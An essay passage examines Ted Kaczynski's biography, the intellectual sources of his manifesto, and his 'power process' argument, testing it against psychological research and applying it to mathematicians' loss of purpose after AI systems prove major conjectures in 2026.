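# Kaczynski's critique of technological society and its revival among opponents of AI

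## Kaczynski, his manifesto and where its ideas came from

Theodore Kaczynski (1942–2023) was an American mathematician who gave up an academic career, moved to a cabin in Montana and, between 1978 and 1995, sent or planted bombs that killed three people and injured 23. In 1995 he got a 35,000-word essay published by threatening to kill more people. *Industrial Society and Its Future* (Kaczynski, 1995) argues that modern technology takes away people's dignity and autonomy, that no reform can prevent this, and that a revolution should therefore bring down the "industrial-technological system", by which he meant modern technology and the economy and institutions that depend on it, taken as a whole. Most people know the essay as the Unabomber manifesto, after UNABOM, the FBI's label for a case that began with attacks on universities and airlines. Paragraphs 171 to 179 concern intelligent machines,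 and writers on AI have quoted them since the late 1990s.

### Life, crimes and publication

Kaczynski grew up in Chicago and its suburbs, entered Harvard at 16 and earned his doctorate at the University of Michigan, where his 1967 dissertation won the prize for the year's best mathematics dissertation. He then taught at Berkeley for two years, resigned in 1969 without giving a reason, and in 1971 settled outside Lincoln, Montana, in a cabin without electricity or running water. He did odd jobs, took money from his family and read a lot of sociology. His lawyers later attributed part of his hostility to a psychology study at Harvard, in which an interrogator belittled students for beliefs they had written down. Kaczynski resented the study but said he was quite confident that it had no significant effect on the course of his life.

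Kaczynski's sixteen bombs killed three people and injured 23. The dead were Hugh Scrutton, who owned a computer store in Sacramento; Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive in New Jersey; and Gilbert Murray, president of the California Forestry Association, who opened a package addressed to his predecessor. The injured included Janet Smith, a university secretary who opened a bomb meant for a professor; John Hauser, a graduate student who lost four fingers and part of his sight; and the geneticist Charles Epstein and the computer scientist David Gelernter, who were both maimed in the same week of June 1993.

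In June 1995 Kaczynski offered to stop killing if a major newspaper printed his essay, and threatened to continue if none did. The Washington Post printed all of it on 19 September 1995 and split the cost with The New York Times. The New York Times reported that day that Attorney General Janet Reno and the FBI had asked for publication, and that the Post hoped it would end the murders. According to *The Unabomber's Ethics*, by the philosopher Ole Martin Moen, the FBI also wanted the essay published because someone might recognise the author. Linda Patrik, the wife of Kaczynski's brother David, suspected Kaczynski before David would believe it. David compared the text with old family letters, found matching turns of phrase and went to the FBI. Agents found more matches, including the unusual word order "eat your cake and have it", and a judge granted a search warrant based on the linguistic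 evidence. Agents arrested Kaczynski at his cabin on 3 April 1996.

Kaczynski's lawyers planned an insanity defence, but he refused it and in 1998 pleaded guilty in return for life imprisonment without parole. The sociologist al-Gharbi (2023) notes that the revolution Kaczynski had hoped for never came, and that few people read the whole manifesto.

Kaczynski's sanity bears on whether his ideas should be treated as arguments or as symptoms of illness. A defence psychiatrist provisionally diagnosed him with schizophrenia. The prosecutors held that he was sane and that his politics were a cover for hatred, quoting a 1971 journal entry in which he called his motive "simply personal revenge". In *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, the political theorist Sean Fleming (2024) examines the rest of that entry, where Kaczynski wanted revenge on "the whole scientific and bureaucratic establishment" and predicted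 that people would deny he cared about freedom. Fleming finds little sign of psychosis and sees no conflict between his personal and political motives. He argues that psychology may help to explain why Kaczynski turned violent, but that only the ideology explains why the victims were scientists and executives rather than people against whom he had a private grudge.

Kaczynski kept writing in prison. *Technological Slavery* (2010, with new editions in 2019 and 2022) collects the manifesto, further essays and his letters to the philosopher David Skrbina. *Anti-Tech Revolution: Why and How* (2016, second edition 2020) argues at greater length that no society can control its own development, and offers advice for a revolutionary movement. He fell ill with cancer and killed himself in a federal prison in North Carolina on 10 June 2023, aged 81.

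### The order of the manifesto

The text consists of 232 numbered paragraphs. After a five-paragraph summary, Kaczynski discusses the psychology of the political left (6 to 32). He attributes to leftists "feelings of inferiority" and "oversocialization", his word for absorbing society's moral rules so deeply that even a forbidden thought brings guilt. From paragraph 33 he describes the power process, the need to have goals and to reach some of them by one's own effort, and blames its disruption for much of the unhappiness in rich countries. He then defines freedom, sets out some "principles of history" and argues that industrial society cannot be reformed (roughly 93 to 139), before claiming that revolution would be easier. Next he discusses the future, first the engineering of human behaviour and then, in the passage on machines, the future of technology itself. He devotes a long section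 to strategy (180 to 206) and ends by returning to leftists, whom he now describes as a danger to his own movement.

### Ellul's idea of technique

Kaczynski's picture of technology comes mostly from Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), a French sociologist and lay theologian whose book *The Technological Society* appeared in French in 1954 and in English ten years later. Ellul wrote about what he called technique, meaning all the methods, in every field of human activity, that people have arrived at by reasoning and that are the most efficient available at a given stage of development. Machines are the most obvious example but only a small part of technique, which also includes bookkeeping, advertising, military drill, office administration, athletic training and propaganda. A farmer who sows on a certain day because his father did is following custom. Sowing becomes a technique once someone compares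 the yields from different sowing dates and keeps the best date.

Ellul's account has two consequences that matter for what Kaczynski made of it. First, when a method has measurably better results than its rivals, nobody really deliberates about adopting it, because a firm or army that declines loses to one that accepts. Second, each technique creates problems that only further techniques can solve. Ellul's example is the English textile industry. The flying shuttle let weavers work faster than spinners could supply them, which led to spinning machines. These produced more yarn than handlooms could use, which led to the power loom. No one planned the sequence. Ellul concluded that technique had come to develop by its own logic, and that people adapt to it far more than they direct it.

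Kaczynski's "system" is close to this. Fleming describes it as including computers and refrigerators as well as methods of advertising and management. Kaczynski recalled in 1998 that the book had delighted him because its author was saying what he had already been thinking, and his brother said it became "Ted's Bible". He also wrote to Ellul. But Ellul was on the left and counted Marx among his main influences, and Yad Vashem honoured him for helping to save French Jews during the war. Mosaic's *The Unabomber, Technology, Nihilism, and a World without Moral Order* (2023) quotes the commentator Stephen Hayward, who observes that Ellul never became an anti-technology radical. One of Ellul's admirers, writing for The Society Pages, complains that Kaczynski "egregiously" misused him.

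### What the archives show about his sources

For years readers could only guess at Kaczynski's other sources from the echoes they heard of Lewis Mumford, Paul Goodman, Rachel Carson and Freud. In a 2021 study written while he was at Cambridge, Fleming used documents instead. The University of Michigan's Labadie Collection holds copies of much that the FBI took from the cabin, including journals, notes and drafts, along with decades of prison letters. It also has footnotes to the manifesto that Kaczynski left out of the version he sent to the newspapers. These footnotes are better evidence than any similarity in wording, because Kaczynski acknowledges his debts in them.

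Fleming found that the manifesto is mainly a synthesis of ideas from three writers: Ellul, the British zoologist Desmond Morris and the American psychologist Martin Seligman. He later identified two smaller influences.

| Idea in the manifesto | Where Kaczynski got it, according to Fleming |
|---|---|
| Technology as a single system outside human control | Ellul |
| People as badly adapted to technological society | Ellul in part, with Morris and popular science |
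| The critique of leftism | Ellul in part |
| Surrogate activity: pursuing an artificial goal for the sake of fulfilment | Morris's "survival-substitute activities" |
| The power process | Morris's "Stimulus Struggle" combined with Seligman's learned helplessness |
| Oversocialization | Apparently the biologist René Dubos |
| Wild nature | The environmental historian Roderick Nash |

Morris, in *The Human Zoo* (1969), compared city dwellers with captive animals. An animal whose keepers feed and protect it no longer has to struggle to survive, but it still needs stimulation, so it invents things to do. Morris thought that much of human culture, from hobbies to art, had grown up in the same way, and he was fairly cheerful about it. In the 1960s Seligman and his colleagues gave dogs electric shocks that the animals could not stop. Many of these dogs later failed to escape shocks that they could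 easily have avoided, and Seligman took this "learned helplessness" as a model of human depression. Kaczynski combined the two ideas, arguing that people grow bored when they don't need to struggle and depressed when their efforts make no difference. Lagarde (2022), in a philosophy thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, also compares Kaczynski's ideas with *The Human Zoo* and Ellul's account of technique.

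Fleming also ruled out some influences. Kaczynski did not read Mumford, Goodman or the anarchist writer John Zerzan until after he had sent off the manifesto, and there is no evidence that he ever read Freud or Carson.

UnHerd's *Is anti-tech terrorism the wave of the future?* (2021) quotes Fleming's summary of the manifesto, which puts Kaczynski's argument in logical order: (1) modern technology forms an indivisible system that nobody controls; (2) human beings are ill-suited to life inside it; (3) if it keeps developing, it will destroy or wholly subordinate them; (4) since it cannot be reformed, only revolution can prevent this; and (5) left-wing activism distracts people from the problem. Much of the first two points and part of the last can be found in writers Kaczynski had read. He added the call to overthrow the system himself. He knew Ellul's work on revolution, but Ellul had not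 drawn that conclusion from his own sociology.

### Nature or technology

One idea in the table comes from the environmental tradition, and because of it many people have taken Kaczynski for an environmentalist. Barnett, in *20 Years Later*, reads the manifesto as an attempt to rouse "like-minded environmental extremists" to violence. The text partly supports this reading. In the first paragraph Kaczynski lists severe damage to the natural world among the results of the Industrial Revolution, and in the fifth he says he wrote little about the destruction of wild nature only because other movements already dealt with it. In paragraph 183 he names wild nature as the positive ideal of his revolution, and in paragraph 184 he explains why: nature is the opposite of technology, most people find it beautiful, and radical environmentalists already exalt it.

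Those reasons sound like marketing, and in paragraph 183 he says that an ideology must be for something to win enthusiastic support. Alston Chase, who published a biography of Kaczynski in 2003, concluded that the passages about nature were an afterthought or, more probably, a cynical bid for followers. He pointed out that "Progress Versus Liberty", an essay from the early 1970s that anticipates much of the manifesto, does not mention nature. Chase also quoted a journal entry in which Kaczynski disowned "the cult of nature-worshipers" and admitted to throwing cans in the woods.

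In a 2024 article in the *American Political Science Review*, Fleming examined whether Kaczynski should be classed as an environmentalist. The classification matters to political scientists because environmental activists almost never kill. A survey of 11,562 illegal acts linked to the environmental and animal rights movements between 1973 and 2010 found four fatal attacks, three of them Kaczynski's. If he is excluded, only one remains. Fleming asked whether Kaczynski's ideas came from environmentalist sources and whether they fit together as environmentalist ideas do. He compared them with radical environmentalism, green anarchism and the ecological far right, using the Michigan papers and a second archive at Pennsylvania Western University. The second archive, which opened only in 2021, holds material supplied by a former FBI linguist.

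Fleming disagrees with Chase about Kaczynski's sincerity, and the dates support Fleming. Kaczynski complained to The Wilderness Society about the management of wild places in February 1969, before he wrote "Progress Versus Liberty" and 26 years before the manifesto. Even the litter has a precedent in Edward Abbey's novel *The Monkey Wrench Gang*, a favourite of radical environmentalists, in which the heroes throw beer cans onto roads they object to.

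He concludes that Kaczynski's motives were anti-technological. Kaczynski had not heard of Earth First!, the best-known radical environmentalist group of the time, until about 1987, when his bombing campaign was nearly a decade old. He did write to Friends of the Earth in the 1970s because, according to his journal, he hoped to meet people who shared his views on technology. Later he urged Earth First! to give at least half of its journal to matters such as genetic engineering, computers and propaganda. Radical environmentalists tend to see nature as a community whose members depend on one another, and most reject violence against people. Kaczynski saw nature as a struggle for survival in which killing was normal, and he used that view to excuse the killings he committed.

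Perhaps the best evidence for Fleming's conclusion is in the manifesto itself. In paragraph 139, Kaczynski accepted that a rational, comprehensive plan might one day settle environmental problems. That would satisfy most environmentalists but would not have satisfied him, because managed nature is not wild in his sense. He defined wild nature in paragraph 183 as whatever is "independent of human management and free of human interference and control", and he counted human nature as part of it. This definition has nothing to do with the health of an ecosystem. In a 2004 letter he said he preferred abandoned land, even land that loggers or miners had ravaged, to a national park, because on abandoned land nobody would stop him from hunting, building a shelter or lighting a fire.

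However, Kaczynski told an interviewer that in the summer of 1983 he hiked to his favourite plateau, found a road through the middle of it, and decided from then on to work on "getting back at the system". His grief over the place seems real, but by then he had been sending bombs for five years, and he had already named the loss of freedom as his grievance in the 1971 journal entry.

Politics also contributed to Kaczynski's environmentalist label. In 1995 the conservative broadcaster Tony Snow likened the manifesto to Vice President Al Gore's book on the environment, and in 2012 the Heartland Institute, which disputes mainstream climate science, put up billboards in Chicago that presented Kaczynski as a believer in global warming. Far-right attackers have since borrowed from him too. The man who attacked a supermarket in Buffalo in 2022 quoted him, according to ICCT's *Ted Kaczynski, Anti-Technology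 Radicalism and Eco-Fascism* (2022). Kaczynski had dismissed ecofascism in a 2020 essay as "an aberrant branch of leftism".

### How original the ideas were

Chase wrote in *The Atlantic* in 2000 that what disturbed him about Kaczynski's ideas was "not that they are so foreign but that they are so familiar". He argued that many Americans distrusted the direction of their civilisation and preferred to call Kaczynski a genius or a madman because the alternative was more frightening. Hayward, quoted in Mosaic, likewise considers Kaczynski's views on technology "neither original nor wholly ill-founded".

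Fleming's research traces the manifesto to a few particular books rather than to a general mood, which might seem to count against Chase. In one respect it supports him, because if Kaczynski sounded like Mumford and Goodman without having read them, then several people had arrived at much the same complaint separately, as one would expect of a commonplace. However, the number of people who share a worry is little evidence of whether it is justified, and Chase's point applies better to the general unease than to the specific claims. Many people feel that technology has got out of hand, but far fewer would accept that human beings have a biological need for the power process, or that every reform of industrial society must fail.

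According to Fleming, the combination of ideas was new, and so was Kaczynski's single-mindedness. Green anarchists and radical environmentalists oppose technology for the sake of other values, and they might change their minds if a technology promoted equality or helped to save a forest. Kaczynski put the destruction of technology above every other goal. Fleming regards him as the founder of a distinct kind of radicalism, and suggested in 2021 that he might become its Marx.

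Because Kaczynski borrowed these ideas, readers can also judge them separately from the killings he committed for them. Ellul, Morris and Seligman published their claims openly, other scholars disputed them, and none of the three thought their claims called for violence.

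## The power process: why he thought ease makes people unhappy

The power process is the most important of the ideas Kaczynski took over and recombined, because his complaint about technology is largely that it takes this process away. He introduced it with a man who can have anything he wants by wishing for it (paragraph 34). The man enjoys himself at first, but later he grows bored and demoralised, and he may become clinically depressed, because he has power but nothing to use it on.

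### Four elements, and three groups of drives

Kaczynski's power process has four elements: a goal, effort towards it, attainment of it, and autonomy. He thought everyone needs goals that take effort and must reach at least some of them. Most people also need autonomy, by which he meant acting on their own initiative and under their own direction. People can go through the power process together, as when six people discuss a goal and jointly reach it. People who carry out rigid orders do not go through it, and neither do members of a group too large for any one of them to influence its decisions. He thought some people need little autonomy, either because their drive for power is weak or because they identify with a powerful organisation.

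He then sorted human drives into three groups: those that take little effort to satisfy, those that take serious effort, and those that stay unsatisfied whatever a person does. He thought that only the second group gave people the power process, and that industry had left too few drives in it. A forager has to work and think to eat, while an employee, in his view, mostly has to turn up on time and obey. Security, he argued, has moved into the third group. A forager can fight off an animal or walk to where there is more food, but someone who lives near a badly run nuclear plant can do very little about it. Rules also block everyday impulses, so an angry man may not fight and a driver in a hurry has to wait at the lights. Love and status still take effort, but for most people not enough. Advertisers create new wants, and earning the money to satisfy them can be hard work, which gives people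 part of their power process.

### Surrogate activities

Kaczynski thought people get another part of the power process from surrogate activities, in which they pursue goals they set merely to have something to work towards. His example was Emperor Hirohito, who had every need provided for and became a distinguished marine biologist.

Kaczynski proposed a thought experiment to tell a surrogate activity from a real goal (paragraph 39). Imagine that someone pursuing a goal instead had to spend most of his time and energy meeting his biological needs, through work that used his body and mind in varied and interesting ways. If he would not feel seriously deprived by never reaching the goal, pursuing it is a surrogate activity. Kaczynski was fairly certain that Hirohito would not have missed learning the anatomy of marine animals. He thought most people would miss sex and love, so he counted these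 as real goals. He listed science, sport, art, humanitarian work and making large fortunes as surrogates, though he granted that people often have other motives for them as well, such as prestige.

He argued the point at greatest length for scientists. He thought curiosity couldn't be their main motive, because each scientist is curious only about the subject he happened to take up. A chemist, for example, has no interest in the classification of beetles. Nor did he think they work mainly for humanity. His example was the physicist Edward Teller, who promoted nuclear power passionately but had also helped to develop the hydrogen bomb. Kaczynski concluded that scientists work for the fulfilment they get from solving problems. On this view, technology advances partly because clever people need something to do.

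Put in order, the argument runs:

1. People need to work towards goals, with some success and some autonomy.
2. Industrial society makes survival easy and puts much else, security above all, beyond the individual's control.
3. For most people, surrogate activities do not make up the loss.
4. Boredom, depression, anxiety and similar troubles are therefore far more common in industrial societies than they were among "primitive" peoples.

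### Effort, competence and control

The idea that people need effort and success has support in mainstream psychology. According to self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan began to develop in the 1970s, people need autonomy, competence (the sense of being able to do things well) and relatedness (close ties to others). In *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures*, Chen and colleagues (2015) surveyed 1,051 young adults in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. In all four countries, people who felt that any one of these needs was better met tended to have greater well-being. The link was equally strong among people who said they had little desire for these things, which counts against Kaczynski's belief that "docile types" can do without autonomy. The survey can't show whether meeting these needs makes people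 happier, since happy people may simply feel more in control.

*The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (Langer and Rodin, 1976) gives more direct evidence of cause, from an experiment with 91 residents on two floors of a Connecticut nursing home. On one floor an administrator told residents that they were responsible for their own lives, and let them choose a houseplant to look after and an evening to see a film. On the other floor he told residents that the staff were responsible for them, and nurses watered the plants. Three weeks later, by the study's ratings, 93 per cent of the residents given more responsibility had improved overall, while 71 per cent of the others had declined. The sample was small, and other differences between the two floors could have affected the result.

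Both studies make it plausible that people do better with some control and some competence, but they give much less support to the conditions Kaczynski attached. In self-determination theory, autonomy means acting willingly, and an employee who believes in the work can do that inside a very large organisation. In the nursing home study, caring for a houseplant was a highly artificial goal, and the home supplied it, whereas Kaczynski held that an opportunity loses its value for people who need autonomy once society hands it to them (paragraph 76). Relatedness is not among his four elements, though he listed the breakdown of families and villages as a lesser cause of modern unhappiness.

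### Whether ease does the damage

Studies of unemployment seem to support him only in part. *Unemployment impairs mental health* (Paul and Moser, 2009) combined 237 studies of people at one point in time and 87 that followed people over time. On average, 34 per cent of the unemployed had psychological problems, against 16 per cent of people with jobs. The studies over time indicated that unemployment causes distress, and that distressed people are also more likely to lose their jobs. But blue-collar workers suffered more than white-collar workers, which is hard to square with Kaczynski's view that lower-level jobs consist mostly of obedience. If he were right, losing such a job should do a worker little harm beyond the loss of the wage. The lost wage does explain some of the harm, because the effect was larger in countries with weak unemployment protection.

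A more basic problem with using these figures to support him is that most unemployed people want something badly, try to get it and fail. They suffer from frustration, not from the ease that Kaczynski thought would harm a man who could get everything by wishing. A lottery winner is closer to that man. *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than comparable players, and the gain did not fade, although the effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. Swedish winners mostly go on working, so the study does not show what happens to people who never need to try again. About such people Kaczynski offered only the general remark that leisured aristocracies become decadent, and the one modern aristocrat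 he named, Hirohito, kept himself busy.

So the evidence that frustration makes people unhappy is stronger than the evidence that ease does. This weakens Kaczynski's claim that comfort itself is harmful. His point about security is still serious, since many people do depend on decisions they can't influence.

### Whether art, sport and science are inferior goals

Long-distance running has all four elements of the power process: a goal, effort, occasional success and, as Kaczynski himself said of surrogate activities (paragraph 41), a good deal of autonomy. By his own definition, running ought to satisfy the need. He could deny this only by adding, in paragraph 64, that full satisfaction requires an external goal such as food, love, status or revenge. His evidence for this extra condition was that people with surrogate goals never rest. The runner always wants to go further, and the scientist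 moves on to the next problem. But a hunter who has eaten today will also be hungry again tomorrow, and Kaczynski did not count this against hunting.

Counting status as a real goal is also a problem for Kaczynski's argument. A scientist who works for a reputation would then have a real goal, and so would a manager seeking promotion, yet he classed climbing the corporate ladder as a surrogate activity.

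His thought experiment also treats love and science unequally. He asked whether people would miss having any relationship at all, but whether Hirohito would miss one narrow subject, the anatomy and life cycles of marine animals. By the standard he applied to science, marriage would be a surrogate activity, since nobody misses a particular spouse he never met. If he had asked whether people would mind never finding anything out or never hearing music, many would surely have said yes. People painted the walls of the Chauvet cave in France more than 30,000 years ago, when life was already a struggle, which is hard to explain if art is mainly a substitute for struggle.

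Kaczynski also gave archaeology and comparative linguistics as examples of research with no conceivable bearing on human welfare. In *The Unabomber's Ethics*, Moen finds the choice odd because archaeologists study the kind of society Kaczynski wanted to restore and linguistic analysis helped convict him.

In paragraph 86 Kaczynski wrote that he would oppose industrial society even if most people in it were well satisfied, partly because he considered it demeaning to meet the need for the power process through surrogate activities. This is a judgement about dignity, which no survey of well-being could confirm or refute. A reader may share it, but the objection then no longer depends on the claim that surrogate activities make people miserable.

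### Distress, and life without industry

Kaczynski also considered crowding, rapid change and the loss of small communities as possible explanations for modern unhappiness. He argued that crowding could not be decisive, since rural America had the same problems in a milder form. He also ruled out change and isolation, because settlers on the American frontier had lived through more of both without apparent harm. The difference, he thought, was that the settlers had brought the change about themselves. This reasoning is sensible, but he judged their mental health by the "optimistic and self-confident tone" of nineteenth-century American society, and a society can have that tone even when many of its people are privately miserable.

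Modern data do not settle the matter either. Twenge and colleagues (2010), in *Birth cohort increases in psychopathology among young Americans, 1938–2007*, compared the scores of 63,706 American college students on the same family of personality tests. By the end of the period, about five times as many scored above the usual cut-offs for psychological problems. Twenge and colleagues thought the best explanation was a cultural shift towards money and status and away from community and meaning, which resembles Kaczynski's claim about artificial wants. But the United States was already industrial in 1938, so these data do not compare people before and after industrialisation. Baxter and colleagues (2014), in *Challenging the myth of an "epidemic" of common mental disorders*, studied worldwide data from 1990 to 2010, when China was industrialising rapidly. They found no evidence that anxiety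 or depression had become more prevalent. The number of people affected had grown because the population had grown and aged.

Surveys give mixed evidence on whether subsistence life is more satisfying. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith et al., 2024) reports that 2,966 people in 19 Indigenous and local communities rated their satisfaction with life at 6.8 out of 10 on average. Several communities with hardly any money were as satisfied as rich countries, so people can live well without much industry. But international polls find that people in rich countries are generally more satisfied than people in poor ones, the opposite of what one would expect from Kaczynski's argument. None of these surveys measures the power process directly, and the communities in the study were not cut off from the industrial world.

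Kaczynski admitted that disease and hunger threatened "primitive man" more than they threaten people now. But he argued that people bear such dangers stoically because they are nobody's fault, whereas threats that other people create leave them humiliated and angry. Moen objects in *The Unabomber's Ethics* that this is a double standard, since rain can fail just as power stations can, and tribes oppressed people just as bureaucrats do. He asks why, if stoicism can stop disease from being bad, it can't do the same for office work. He adds that average life expectancy at birth has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century. Kaczynski acknowledged longer lives in his first paragraph but gave them little weight afterwards.

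Part of Moen's objection fails because Kaczynski was partly making a claim about psychology, and people quite plausibly resent a harm more when somebody else has imposed it on them. But people without modern technology often blamed their misfortunes on other people too. In *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937), the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described a Central African people who commonly blamed illness and death on the witchcraft of particular neighbours.

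Kaczynski did not think life without industry was idyllic. He mentioned the abuse of women among Australian Aboriginal people, and in *Letter to J.N.* (2001) he would not say that every "primitive" people lived a less regimented life than modern people do, citing the ritual obligations of the Ainu of Japan. But in paragraph 75 he describes a satisfying life as that of a man who hunts, raises a family and accepts old age. He said the power process was "more complex" in young women and that he would not discuss it.

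### A mathematician after the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians announced the next day that it had passed their checks. That same week, more than three years after Kaczynski's death, one of his letters went viral for its prediction that AI would lead to the end of human-centred mathematics, according to *Ted Kaczynski's deadly rationalism* (Sagar, 2026).

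Kaczynski thought little of the mathematician's life he had given up. In *Ted Kaczynski letter to M.K.* (2017), he recalled that he enjoyed solving problems but found the subject empty. He thought applied mathematics would have helped the society he hated, and that pure mathematics was "only a game". He never understood why his colleagues were content to spend their lives on it.

A number theorist might have spent twenty years trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis. She chose the goal herself, worked hard at it, and proved smaller results along the way, though she never reached it. Her work had every element of the power process, though Kaczynski would have doubted that the goal was real. After November 2026 nobody can be the first to prove the hypothesis, and AI may settle the next conjecture she picks when she has barely begun. In Kaczynski's terms, getting a theorem proved is moving into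 the group of things that take little effort, while proving it before AI does is moving into the group of things that are impossible however hard people try.

But if mathematics is only a game, this should not trouble her much. Chess players kept playing after a computer beat the world champion in 1997. She could treat the conjecture as a puzzle and not look up the answer. Some mathematicians describe their work as play. According to an essay in Boston Review, Pierre Deligne, who won the Abel Prize, chose his career when he learned that "one could earn one's living by playing".

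Others have reacted as though they had lost more than a game. OpenAI had released hundreds of mathematical results in October, and *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (Thompson, 2026) quotes the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin, who said that the company had "annihilated my field of research" and that he had cried. Steven Strogatz of Cornell, who had also cried, told Thompson about a letter in which Archimedes expected later discoverers to add theorems he had not found. Strogatz felt that Archimedes was writing to people like him, and he feared losing his place in a conversation that had gone on for two thousand years.

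Thompson accepts that some of the grief is wounded pride. But Kaczynski counted status as a real goal, so even mathematicians grieving for their pride have lost something real by his standards. Strogatz's explanation is a bigger problem for Kaczynski, because a mathematician who wants to contribute something that others will build on does not want the result merely for the sake of having worked for it. Kaczynski might reply that a hunter's goals are safer, since no company can take away the need to eat. But a drought can still ruin a hunter by taking away the means of meeting that need.

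The number theorist still has something left to do. Peter Scholze, another leading mathematician, holds that the goal of research is human understanding of mathematics. *End of Civilization News* quotes him in support of the Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI and mathematics that more than 2,400 people have signed, according to *"there's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics*. Even if a machine proves a theorem for her, she still has to understand it herself, which may take a lot of effort. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes how his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, read OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a result she had worked towards for as long as he had known her. She found the paper nearly impossible to follow without AI's help. She also imagined a future that would be "heavenly" for mathematicians with creative ideas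 that AI could check and carry out.

Whether that future would last is less clear. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026) treats good conjectures as a limited resource. Mathematicians used to replenish it because struggling with old problems gave them the taste to pose new ones. If AI settles the problems without that struggle, people may lose the ability to set themselves worthwhile goals as well as the chance to reach them. Alpöge is more hopeful. In his announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he called the proof the loss of a "principal guiding light" for him but believed it was part of a dawn across science. Unlike most number theorists, he had taken part in the effort, guiding the early work before Claude outpaced him.

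### Meaning when AI does the work

Much of the public argument about a world where AI does the work concerns income, but the power process describes needs that income alone doesn't meet. A government could replace the wages of everyone AI displaces and still leave them with nothing difficult to attempt and no say in what happens to them. The four elements of the power process also help distinguish losses that people tend to treat as one. A student who lets an AI write her essay gives up the effort. A warehouse worker who takes every instruction from software loses autonomy, though he may work harder than before. A number theorist keeps her autonomy and can work as hard as she likes, but because of AI she may never again be the first to prove anything important. These people need different remedies, and money alone wouldn't help any of them much.

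Given the nursing home evidence, the remedies might be easier to find than Kaczynski supposed. People can benefit from modest, artificial goals provided by an institution, as long as they have real choices to make. He would have dismissed this as a form of control, and he expected the system to alter people until they stopped minding it.

Kaczynski's example of a good life in paragraph 75 is a hunter who gets meat because his family needs food, and who can accept old age because he has raised his children. Kaczynski thought physical necessity made the hunter's goals real, but it may have mattered at least as much that other people depended on him. If so, a nurse or a teacher has a real goal even in industrial society, and so does a mathematician whose results other people build on. AI could take such goals away even from people who still have to struggle, because it could do the things others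 had depended on them to do.

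## Why he held that technology cannot be steered or reformed

Kaczynski believed that industrial society makes people unhappy by disrupting the power process, and that any reform meant to repair it, such as giving employees more say or banning the worst inventions, would fail. In the manifesto he argued this from history and from the way technologies depend on one another. In 2011 he added an argument from natural selection, and AI researchers have since made a very similar argument about competition between AI developers.

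Kaczynski's argument in the manifesto is about freedom, which he defined in paragraph 94 as control by an individual or small group over the life-and-death matters of their own existence, such as food, shelter and defence. By this definition, a woman who votes, publishes and travels as she likes is not free if she buys her food from a supermarket chain.

### Five principles of history

Kaczynski divided history into unpredictable events and long-term trends, and he proposed five principles about the trends (paragraphs 99 to 107):

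1. A small change to a long-term trend almost never lasts. Reformers clean up a corrupt government, then they relax and the corruption returns.
2. A change big enough to alter such a trend permanently will alter the whole society, because its parts depend on one another.
3. Nobody can predict the results of so big a change, unless other societies have already been through the same one.
4. Nobody can design a new kind of society on paper and expect it to work as designed.
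5. People therefore do not choose the form of their society. It develops through a process of social evolution that escapes rational control.

Kaczynski claimed that technology has steadily strengthened large organisations at the expense of individual freedom since the Industrial Revolution. He argued that a modest reform in favour of freedom would run against that trend and soon fade. A reform big enough to last would disrupt society in ways nobody could foresee, so reformers would either not dare to begin or retreat once they saw the disruption. He thought only revolutionaries, by which he meant people who accepted dangerous and unpredictable change, could succeed.

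Kaczynski admitted that his principles were rules of thumb with exceptions, and that the one about small changes was "almost a tautology", since nobody would call a trend long-term if small changes could divert it. That makes the principle hard to use, because people can't tell in advance which trends small changes could divert. He answered the apparent counterexample of the American Revolution by saying that British society had already been moving towards representative government. According to John Jacobi's review of *Anti-Tech Revolution*, he later explained the success of feminism in the same way. In hindsight, one can explain any lasting reform like this. Slavery had existed for thousands of years, and by 1888 every country in the Americas had abolished it. Kaczynski could have answered that industry had made slavery obsolete, but few people in 1780 would have seen a trend towards abolition.

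Kaczynski argued that industrial society must restrict freedom because production depends on huge numbers of people following rules (114 to 120). When a decision affects a million people, each has on average a one-millionth share in making it. He thought small communities couldn't escape this by governing themselves because, for example, pesticide from one farm may pollute drinking water hundreds of miles downstream. He believed technical necessity guided both capitalism and socialism, so he blamed neither for these restrictions.

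The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out how much difference politics can make. North and South Korea began with the same culture and similar technology. South Korea now has far more advanced technology, and its government interferes far less in people's lives. Kaczynski could reply that South Koreans still don't control their own food supply. That is true, but his definition of freedom has little to do with what most people fear losing.

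### Whether the good parts need the bad parts

Kaczynski next claimed that modern technology is a single system, so people cannot keep its good parts and get rid of the bad ones (121). His example was medicine, which depends on progress in chemistry, physics and computer science, and on equipment that only a rich and technologically advanced society can make. This shows that hospitals need a large industrial base, but not that the base must keep every one of its products. Hospitals need a chemical industry, but they never needed leaded petrol, and the last country still selling it for cars stopped in 2021.

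The claim is more plausible when a single invention has many uses. An AI model that can find flaws in software can help an engineer repair them or a criminal exploit them. Nobody can keep such an invention and remove the danger, so people have to control how others use it, which means more of the regulation Kaczynski objected to.

He also thought that medical progress would do harm by itself (122). He argued that if doctors cured diabetes, people with a genetic tendency to it would have as many children as anyone else, and the genes would spread until society needed eugenics or genetic engineering. But genes do not spread merely because natural selection has stopped removing them. They become more common mainly through new mutations, which takes a great many generations, and doctors have had insulin only since 1922.

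He also did not think medical ethics could limit genetic engineering (124). Whoever wrote a code of ethics for it, he argued, would impose their own values on everyone else's genes. He thought only a complete ban would protect freedom, but he was sure no technological society would ever adopt one, because many uses, such as removing a hereditary disease, would seem plainly good.

### The motor car, from choice to necessity

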